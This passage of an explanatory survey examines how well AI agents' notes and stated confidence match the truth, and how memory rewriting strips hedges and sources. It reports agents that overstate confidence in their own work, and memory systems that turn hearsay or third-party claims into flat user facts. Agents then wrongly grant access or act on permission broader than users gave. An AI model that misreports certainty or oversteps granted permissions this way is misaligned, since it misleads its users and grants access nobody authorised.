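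Models that answered from retrieved passages in the citation studies had their sources in the context, which a note-writer may not. After compaction, an agent may have only a summary, so its position is closer to that of the models that Seifi and Seyfi asked to cite from memory. Even in systems built for research, the model that writes the report may work from other agents' notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines reports whose writer received a plan, a list of checked links, and one-page research notes, each with its own numbered references. Reference 2 in one note could be a different page from reference 2 in the next, so a writer that copied the number without the link would cite the wrong source.

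In other ways, labeling a note is easier than citing a paper. A model that cites from memory has to pick one work out of millions and get its title, authors and date right. The grocery agent has only four log entries to choose from, and most of its notes restate a single short result. Research agents combine claims from dozens of long web pages, so their poor scores probably overstate how often an agent would misreport a stock count.

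The hardest citation error to detect, naming a source that supports the claim but that the model didn't use, may matter less in a note. If the product sheet lists seven months and the agent writes nine from memory, comparing the note with the log will reveal the mismatch. If the sheet and the agent's memory both have nine, the log can't show which one the agent used, but the figure still matches the sheet. The reader is worse off only if they take the note as independent confirmation of the sheet, or the sheet as confirmation of what the model remembered.

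## How well stated confidence matches the truth

Even a correct source label does not show how likely a note is to be true. If the grocery agent marks "no oat milk is on order" as inferred, it still has to decide in the next session whether to buy more. A confidence label would help only if the agent's labels are well calibrated.

### How to score confidence labels

Suppose an agent marks ten notes 90%, and six of them are true. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between the two figures. An examiner sorts the notes into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

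$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of notes, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average confidence, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of them that are true. All ten notes fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30.

The *Brier score* treats each note separately:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

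In this formula $p_i$ is the confidence in note $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the note is true and 0 if it is false. Each of the six true notes adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the four false ones adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, where lower is better. If the agent had marked all ten notes 60%, the score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Marking every note 50%, which gives no view on whether any of them is true, always scores 0.25, so the 90% labels scored worse than that.

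The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really assigns. ECE lacks this property. Labels of 60% on all ten notes have an ECE of 0, yet they don't help a reader choose which notes to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, therefore also measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, here the chance that a true note has a higher label than a false one, with ties counting as half. Four ways of marking the same ten notes show how the measures differ:

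| How the agent marks the ten notes | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All at 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Five at 80% (four true), five at 40% (two true) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| The six true notes at 99%, the four false ones at 95% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The last row has the worst ECE and Brier score but potentially the most useful labels. Given a record of which notes were true, a simple program could learn that a 95% label from this agent means the note is false. No such conversion could separate true notes from false ones in the first two rows, because every note there has the same label.

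*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) makes the same point about software that acts on a model's output when its confidence is high enough. In the paper, the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus a term for how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, plus a term that depends only on the share of right answers. In the example, that last term is 0.24. The 90% labels add 0.09 for calibration error, and the labels in the third row subtract 0.04 for separating right notes from wrong ones.

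### Confidence in answers to single questions

Most measurements of stated confidence use questions with known answers. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each three times, and had the models state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact arithmetic, specific words from well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

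Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among the four options and always states 25%.

That baseline is harsh for a model that knows many of the answers. The guesser scores well because it is usually wrong and states low confidence. A model that is right two-thirds of the time and states 67% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated but would still score about 0.22. The last column below gives this constant-confidence score, accuracy × (1 − accuracy), for several of the models.

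| Who answered | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with one constant, calibrated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this comparison, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was informative even though the model did not reach the random baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more informative than a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was worse than a constant, although it was among the newest models in the test. The two leading models had the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, while Opus 4.6's confidence improved more on the constant. The volunteer's confidence improved on it the most.

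Multiple-choice questions also give a model a reference point that notes lack. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among four options, and the models defaulted to that figure for the unknowable questions. An agent rating its guess about the Thursday van has no list of alternatives.

#### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with most of the analysis registered in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

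To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers had models guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year margin, they stated 34.2% on average, but the true probability, based on life tables, was 9.6%. On easier versions they tended to be underconfident. The five reasoning models did much better overall than the six chat models. The reasoning models' confidence averaged 53.5% against a true average of 54.2%, while the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5% against a true average of 52.8%.

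People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues favor a statistical explanation, in which this happens because confidence follows difficulty only loosely. If the pattern carries over to notes, which also vary in difficulty, the grocery agent will be too unsure of the carton count, which it only had to copy, and too sure that no oat milk is on order.

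#### Measurements on newer models

Models from the second half of 2026 can be well calibrated on easy material. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time, with average confidence of 97.9%. Claude Fable 5 was right just as often, with average confidence of 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84.3% of the time, with average confidence of 97.8%.

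Sánchez also had agents answer questions from folders of invented financial documents. When the folders contained irrelevant files, accuracy was 77.9% for Fable 5 and 78.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. He concludes that the agents stated about the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This task resembles an agent's work more than the chart quiz does, because the agent has to find the evidence before reporting it.

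A low calibration error on hard problems may not show that a model can tell which of its answers are right. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test with 398 proof problems from theoretical computer science, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, but a verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model that stated 2% confidence in every proof would do just as well. *TCSAlgBench* warns that the figure doesn't show that Opus 4.8 can identify its rare successes. GPT-5.6 Sol had 12–18% of its proofs accepted, depending on how long it reasoned, and its calibration error was 4–12%.

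A related model did far worse at predicting which open problems it could solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. They dropped 13, mostly because the problem was already solved or the statement was flawed. For the remaining 87, the model forecast an average 61.7% chance of success, but it settled only 9 (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093.

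The model picked the problems itself, so it probably included many whose difficulty it had underestimated, and the gap may overstate its usual overconfidence. Its forecasts were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly finished proof.

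### Why stated confidence runs high

Models are better calibrated before developers train them as assistants. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training. It measured confidence by the probability each model gave to its answer, not by a figure the model stated. The training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

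One explanation is that training rewards guessing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that models learn to give an answer, even a wrong one, rather than "I don't know". If a grader awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. The reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so this scheme doesn't train it to state 20%.

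An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the second half of this argument more than the first. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 59% to 64%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32. On general questions, ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52. Most of the overconfidence was present before the training and remained after it.

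#### What the model's internal states contain

A model can have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence suggests. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times to measure how often each model was right. They then trained a *probe*, a linear formula applied to the model's hidden state, to predict that rate before the model began its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy.

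A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden state. The cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. So the model's stated confidence appears to come mostly from something other than its best evidence about whether it will be right.

The relationship between confidence and accuracy got worse when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same prompt. The directions for high confidence and high accuracy partly agreed when the model only gave a rating (cosine up to 0.26), but opposed each other when it did both (cosine as low as −0.63). The rating came first, so a persuasive solution the model had already written can't have influenced it. This is a reason to request a note's confidence label in a separate step, though nobody has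 shown that the effect occurs in large models.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar gap in models trained to reason at length. A probe was almost perfectly calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' stated confidence did.

### A model's confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six open-weight models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options given as the answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They tested every option both ways and asked each time how confident the model was that the answer was right.

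Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The table gives the average difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is correct | 0.158 | 0.076 |
| A stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.112 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.222 |

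Phrases produced the largest average difference, which is a problem for agents that mark their notes "high" or "low" instead of giving a number. However, the difference varied a lot. With percentages, it was 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 for Qwen3 30B. The average difference was smaller for school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions.

The researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, including ones it would have rejected, so placing an answer there was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. At least in the percentage version, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which may explain some of the effect.

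Moving the answer to the user's message improved calibration, but almost any general reduction in confidence would have done so, because three of the four options were always wrong. The same reduction could make an agent's labels worse if nine out of ten of its notes are true. The models also remained overconfident about answers from the user. Their confidence in the four options, only one of which could be right, added up to 135–243% on average, compared with 198–315% when the answers appeared to be their own.

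#### Notes rated at writing and notes read later

These experiments didn't involve notes, so we can only infer how they apply to agents. An agent that rates a note while writing it does so in its own turn, where the ownership effect would raise the rating. In a later session, the agent reads the same note through a file-reading tool. If models treat tool output like a user's message, the agent will be less confident in the note. It might rate "no oat milk is on order" at 90% in the evening and 70% the next morning, although the orders haven't changed.

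The later rating is also based on less information. Miao and Ungar cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that a model stores its confidence alongside the answer and retrieves it when asked. When only the text of a note is saved to a file, that stored confidence is lost. The query results are lost too, unless the harness supplies them again.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Tool outputs usually contain facts, so a model may trust a file more than it would trust a user. The agents that Liang and colleagues tested acted on notes that recorded far broader permission than the user had stated. And if the file contains the old 90% label, the agent may just repeat it.

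Until someone tests this directly, a harness should treat ratings from the two occasions as different measurements. It could record when the agent made each rating, and hide the old rating when prompting the agent for a new one.

### Agents' predictions about their own work

Agents are even more overconfident about whole tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success before the work started, after reading the finished code, and after reading the code with instructions to look for bugs.

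| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted beforehand | Predicted after review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Reading the finished code didn't clearly improve the models' predictions. The AUC was 0.53–0.64 for predictions made beforehand and 0.51–0.58 after an ordinary review. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be chance, but AUC was lower after review for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is.

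These results suggest that presenting a model's work as someone else's does not eliminate overconfidence. The reviewing agent received the code as another agent's proposal, rather than in its own turn, and was still far too confident. In a smaller comparison with 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini were more confident in GPT's code than in Gemini's.

Every model's predictions were best calibrated when it looked for bugs. In one task, the agent tried to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier, but its fix failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the identifier through the program, found that a later function would leave it out, and estimated 25%.

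For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence by nearly the same amount on successful and failed tasks (0.11 and 0.12), so it added no information about which tasks had failed. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on failed tasks, as it would with an informative check, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Agreement between models was also poor evidence. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction about success in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Endorsement by three agents therefore adds little credibility to a note if all three are similarly optimistic.

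#### Confidence during long tasks

*Last Step Matters* (2026) measured agents' confidence during long web searches. Halfway through, the agents stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the searches succeeded. Their confidence at the final step was better calibrated but still too high. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models controlling agents in a physical or simulated environment judged their own success before and after attempting tasks. Their judgments were more accurate afterwards, but they also became more confident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.09–0.35.

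A model's confidence can also fall during a task that it goes on to complete successfully. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the programming tasks. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%, and it fell on both successful and failed tasks. An agent that writes notes throughout a task might give the later ones lower confidence just because it is further along.

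An agent that badly overestimates its success on whole tasks could still be reasonably calibrated on each fact it records in its notes, because a single mistake can make a task fail. If a task depends on ten independent facts, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

#### How the kind of tool affects confidence

The tool an agent uses may also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the small model Qwen2.5-3B with and without tools, using only questions it got wrong in every condition, so high confidence was always a mistake.

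| Questions | Tool | Confidence without the tool | With the tool | With the tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NQ) | Search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Multi-step knowledge (HotpotQA) | Search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Running code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Running code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A code interpreter reports an error when code fails, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as a sign that its answer is sound.

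The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model used search only for knowledge questions and code only for mathematics. Confidence in mathematics also started so high that it could hardly rise. But the explanation matches the tool-failure tests, in which models were more honest about errors than about incomplete data. In the grocery case, the 30 tidy rows from query B could make the agent more confident than if it had never run the query.

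### Remedies and the data they need

The simplest remedies change how someone asks for the rating. In the main test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, moving the answer into the user's message lowered ECE by 0.10–0.26 on average, depending on how they asked for the rating. The instruction to look for bugs lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about twice the cost of an ordinary review. Neither method requires knowing which answers were right, so a harness could use both on notes straight away. However, checking whether the methods had overcorrected would require that knowledge.

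#### Rescaling stated confidence

If the outcomes are known, a program can learn to convert stated confidence into realistic probabilities. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT's ordinary reviews and reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, much better than the bug-hunting instruction achieved. But the conversion doesn't improve the ranking. GPT's AUC was 0.58, so for most tasks the corrected figures must have been close to the overall success rate, like the ten notes all marked 60%.

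#### Training with a proper scoring rule

Developers can also make the reward depend on stated confidence. Wang and colleagues describe a reward based on the Brier score:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.33 when it states 90% and 0.24 when it states 60%, as in the example of the ten notes. It therefore scores higher when it states its actual accuracy.

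This reward gives a model little reason to attempt hard questions. A model that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so attempting a question with a 20% chance of success earns 0.04, while writing nonsense with 0% confidence earns 0 and takes no effort. When Xuan and colleagues trained a search agent with this reward, its ECE on general-knowledge questions fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. They then designed a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 and no wrong answer more than 0. Accuracy rose to 45.5%, and ECE rose to 0.30.

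Another obstacle is that models rarely state low confidence. Wang and colleagues found that three models stated less than 50% in under 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. A model in this kind of training learns only from the confidence levels it states, so it rarely learns when stating 30% would have scored higher than stating 95%.

One solution, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the overall success rate and its own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for each right answer and 30% for each wrong one, so the targets average 60%. The usual training with the Brier reward follows. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.34 in the original model to 0.14 with the Brier reward alone and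 0.09 with CalibSFT added. On general questions, which the training didn't cover, it fell from 0.47 to 0.31 and then to 0.18. The method also worked with the labels "low", "medium" and "high".

#### Using signals from inside the model

For each question, Miao and Ungar adjusted the model's hidden state until its stated confidence matched their probe's prediction. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B. They needed access to the model's internals and thousands of graded answers to train the probe.

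Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, ignore the model's stated confidence and estimate confidence from the whole run. They compute 48 features from the probabilities the model gave its own words, such as how they changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, and what they were at the beginning and end. A simple statistical model then learns which features are associated with success. A few hundred graded runs are enough to train it.

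The results on three question sets show again why ECE isn't enough:

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The very hard questions had the largest improvement in ECE and the smallest in AUC. The calibrator learned that the agent usually failed on these questions, but it became only slightly better at identifying the successes.

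#### Why notes are harder to calibrate

Most of these methods depend on someone knowing which answers were right:

| Remedy | Known outcomes needed? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Present the answer as the user's | No | None |
| Look for bugs before rating | No | None |
| Rescale stated confidence | Yes | None |
| Train with a proper scoring rule | Yes | Ability to train the model |
| Correct the figure with a probe | Yes | Hidden states |
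| Fit a calibrator to the whole run | Yes | Word probabilities |

Researchers can check task outcomes with answer keys and software tests, but nobody grades an agent's notes. Even a record of which tasks succeeded would be only partly useful for judging notes, because an agent can complete a task despite a false note or fail despite accurate ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state at every step how confident they are that the whole task will eventually succeed, so that figure can't serve as a confidence label for a note. The calibrator from Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation because it produces one figure for the entire run.

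Using a calibrator trained on another task is risky. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on short factual questions worked well on other factual questions, with an ECE of 0.07, but had an ECE of 0.30 on graduate-level science. Another, trained on multiple-choice exams, had an ECE of 0.50 on the very hard expert questions. A calibrator trained on seven question sets did better, with an ECE of 0.12 on an unfamiliar test of general assistants. Notes about stock and deliveries could easily differ more from any of these tests than the tests differ from each other.

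Some notes get checked in the course of work. On Thursday, for example, the owner will find out whether the van came before the shop opened. But these notes aren't a random sample, and an agent could be well calibrated on deliveries and badly wrong about shelf lives. The owner would learn more by checking a random selection. A random sample of fifty notes marked 90% would show what share of such notes are true, to within about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found, but not to tell 90% from 85%.

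## What rewriting does to sources and hedges

An accurate label is useful only if it is still there when somebody reads the note. Models rewrite an agent's notes during compaction and consolidation, and the words that give a claim's source and certainty are among the first they drop.

### Why rewriting drops hedges

Suppose the grocery owner had been less sure, and the agent had noted, "The owner thinks the wholesaler delivers on Thursdays now, but hasn't checked." That night a model shortens the day's notes and writes, "The wholesaler delivers on Thursdays." An agent asked for the delivery day would give the same answer from either note, and the second is less than half as long.

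In *Explicit, Not Longer* (August 2026), Kwon argues that memory systems face this trade-off all the time. Developers tune them for fewer tokens, faster responses and better retrieval, which encourages dropping any word that isn't needed for the answer, including hedges, attributions and dates. In an earlier study that Kwon cites, 55% of memories drawn from hearsay in conversations lost the wording that showed how well founded the claim was, compared with 7% of memories drawn from business email.

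### From a casual remark to a dated fact

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, June 2026) tested how two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, consolidate conversations. The conversations contained a casual, second-hand remark that a colleague had moved to a role with wider access rights. In every trial, both products stored the remark as a flat, dated statement of her new access level. A third store, which saved each message word for word, never did this.

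The choice of model made little difference. Kwon ran mem0 with four models, and each turned at least four of five phrasings of the remark into flat facts. Zep, a memory service that reconciles new facts with old ones, did a little better. It stored none of the claims worded with "probably" as flat facts, but it stored 11 of 12 rumors and all 12 claims attributed to someone that way. It also kept the original message alongside the stored fact.

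A remark can also be true when somebody makes it and become false later. Kwon also wrote sessions in which the colleague really had wider access at first and then lost it. When the session mentioned the change, both products updated their records, and an agent using them granted nothing it shouldn't have. When the change happened outside the session, both kept the old fact with no sign that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The grocery agent could make the same mistake if the wholesaler went back to Tuesdays and nobody mentioned it.

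### What later decisions depend on

Rewriting removes the hedge and the source together, so Kwon tested them separately. An agent had to grant, deny or pass on requests for access, and its memory contained a false claim that the requester had a higher access level than she did. Kwon varied only the wording of the claim. The test used five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

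| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% for all five models |
| Flat statement that "a user states" | 47% for Haiku, 79–81% for the others |
| Flat statement falsely credited to an official record | 81% for all five |
| "Reportedly" | 68% for Llama, 81% for the others |
| "Probably" | 0% for the two Claude models, 24–40% for the others |
| "Rumor has it" | 40% for GPT-4o mini, 0% for the others |
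| "A user thinks" | 0% for all five |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The 81% reflects the mix of requests, because the agents granted everything that the false access level would have allowed. "A user states" and "a user thinks" name the same source, but the agents made mostly wrong decisions with the first wording and no wrong decisions with the second. They responded to how confident the wording was and hardly at all to who had supposedly said it. When the memory flatly understated a person's access level, the three models that Kwon tested wrongly refused every request, so the agents weren't just inclined to say yes.

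"Reportedly" was the hedge that failed to stop models from granting access. GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt when explaining why they granted it. Sonnet called the claim unverified in 18 of 19 explanations but still granted the request. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only about 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay, so this weakness may be fading.

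These results are discouraging for source labels, which leave a claim's wording unchanged. When Kwon added an "unverified" tag to the flatly stated facts in mem0, wrong grants fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Changing the wording of the claim worked better. A prompt telling the memory-writing model to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and left confident statements as confident as before.

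But preserving a hedge helps only if the model reading it takes it into account. With the word-for-word store, Sonnet responded to the casual wording of the original remark and granted no requests, while the other four models wrongly granted as many as they had with mem0.

Kwon also tried telling the agents not to trust the memory at all. This eliminated nearly all the wrong grants, but the agents then passed every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon instead gave agents a reliable directory to check the memory against, the three models tested with it decided every case correctly. Similarly, the grocery agent could look up the wholesaler's delivery schedule before planning around Thursday.

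Kwon worked alone and constructed all of these scenarios, so the percentages don't show how often such errors happen in real use. Each request had a known right answer, however, so no model had to judge the decisions.

### Putting the hedge in a field

In a pilot for the August paper, Kwon tried restoring hedges that notes had lost. Software checked ten notes for missing hedges and asked the model to restore them in eight. This used 23.4% more input tokens and changed none of the final results. The model mostly restored the hedges as asides in brackets, and the next round of compression removed them again. In a few notes, it happened to write the hedge on its own labelled line, and three of those four hedges survived.

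Four notes prove nothing, so Kwon designed an experiment to compare the two forms. For the delivery day, they would look like this:

- *Labelled fields*: "CLAIM: The wholesaler delivers on Thursdays. SOURCE: the owner. CERTAINTY: unverified."
- *Bracketed aside*: "The wholesaler delivers on Thursdays (per the owner; unverified)."

Kwon wrote 60 claims in both forms, with the same content in each. A model then had to compress each note and seven unrelated ones into a total of 25 or 12 words. Afterwards, a model that saw only the compressed text and the claim judged whether the text stated the claim as fact, qualified it, or left it out.

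When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the compression, the hedge survived in 30.3% of trials with fields and 14.4% with asides. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. On Haiku, fields did better for 37 of the 60 claims and worse for 2, with the rest tied. On Sonnet, they did better for 30 and worse for 8. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before running them on Haiku. The hedge survived in 28.6% of trials with fields and 13.1% with asides, almost the same difference as in the first Haiku run.

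Fields can help by keeping the claim in memory or by keeping it qualified. At the 25-word limit on Haiku, they mostly did the second:

| What happened to the claim | Labelled fields | Bracketed aside |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with its hedge | 44% | 21% |
| Kept as a bare fact | 11% | 28% |
| Dropped | 45% | 52% |

Even with fields, a claim that survived this compression lost its hedge about one time in five.

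Kwon compares the fields to the markers that some languages require speakers to use to show how they know something, such as verb endings in Eastern Pomo. An empty slot is easier to notice than a missing optional word. The comparison fits the result but doesn't fully explain it. When Kwon varied one feature of the notes at a time, adding labels helped on both models, and adding length without information helped on neither. Stating the hedge in a full sentence helped a lot on Haiku and hardly at all on Sonnet. Overall, the experiment found no detectable difference between fields and hedges written in full sentences. One practical advantage of fields is that a simple program can check whether they are filled in.

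Fields work badly when sources disagree. If the owner says Thursday and the wholesaler's website says Friday, the writer has to fit both into a single SOURCE field and ends up adding a subordinate clause. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst involved conflicting sources. A format with room for several sources might solve the problem, but Kwon didn't test one.

The finding applies to severe compression, since the effect was small when the model had more room. It also depends on one author's choice of claims. An earlier version with ten claims, all about office work, found no reliable difference on the same two models. In most runs, the same model compressed the notes and judged the result, although checks by a program that used no model and by Kwon, who read 50 results, showed an effect in the same direction.

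### When someone else's claim becomes the user's

Besides changing how strongly a claim is hedged, rewriting can change whose claim it is. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Memory Becomes Authority* with 350 matched pairs of conversations. They started from 50 customer-service conversations about flights, shopping and phone contracts, and added the same claim to each in two ways. In one version the user stated the claim directly, and in the other it came from another source, such as a report quoted in a tool's output or a suggestion by the assistant, and the user never endorsed it.

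For example, a user asks about a cancellation policy. In one version she mentions her home city, and in the other it appears in a third-party report in the tool's reply. If the stored memory in the second case is just "The user's home city is" followed by the name, it has the same standing as something she said herself. Zhan and colleagues count that as an *authority upgrade*. The claim may well be true, but a later agent could use it to change her profile without asking.

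The 350 pairs covered seven kinds of upgrade. Besides facts about the user, these included outside procedures turned into standing rules, options into decisions, and suggestions into preferences.

The researchers tested seven memory-writing prompts on seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Five of the prompts were adapted from existing memory products, so the results apply to the instructions and not to the products. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of prompt and model. The exception was a mem0 prompt with GPT-5.5, which stored none of the 350 unendorsed claims and so had nothing to upgrade.

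On average, the models dropped 74.0% of the unendorsed claims, upgraded 17.8%, and stored 8.2% with their source or status intact. They therefore upgraded about two-thirds of the claims they kept. GPT-5.5 had the lowest average upgrade rate, 5.2%, mainly because it kept so few of these claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more and had the highest rate, 30.4%.

The counts for each prompt, added up over the seven models, show how much the instructions mattered:

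| Memory-writing prompt | Instruction about sources | Unendorsed claims kept | Share of those upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0-inspired | Leave out source information | 17% | 96% |
| Mem0 classic | Use only user and assistant messages | 8% | 95% |
| Minimal | None | 25% | 85% |
| Letta | None | 30% | 73% |
| Graphiti | Don't add comments about confidence | 33% | 72% |
| Mem0 additive | Attribute claims to the user or the assistant | 34% | 50% |
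| LangMem | Mark uncertain or reported claims as such | 34% | 47% |

The two prompts that asked for attribution or caveats had the lowest shares of upgrades, but they still failed about half the time. Because the prompts also differ in other ways, Zhan and colleagues ran a further experiment that changed only the instruction. They took the minimal prompt and marked the sentence that the model had to store. The model then kept 83.5% of unendorsed claims, up from 25.3%, and upgraded 55.8% of all such claims, up from 21.6%. The upgrade rates in ordinary use were therefore low partly because the model forgot many of the claims.

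The researchers then added an instruction to preserve who had made each claim, how certain it was, and whether the user had endorsed it. The models kept almost as many claims as before, but upgrades fell to 9.9%, ranging from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. With a good model, such an instruction therefore prevents most upgrades, but it has to be included in the prompt.

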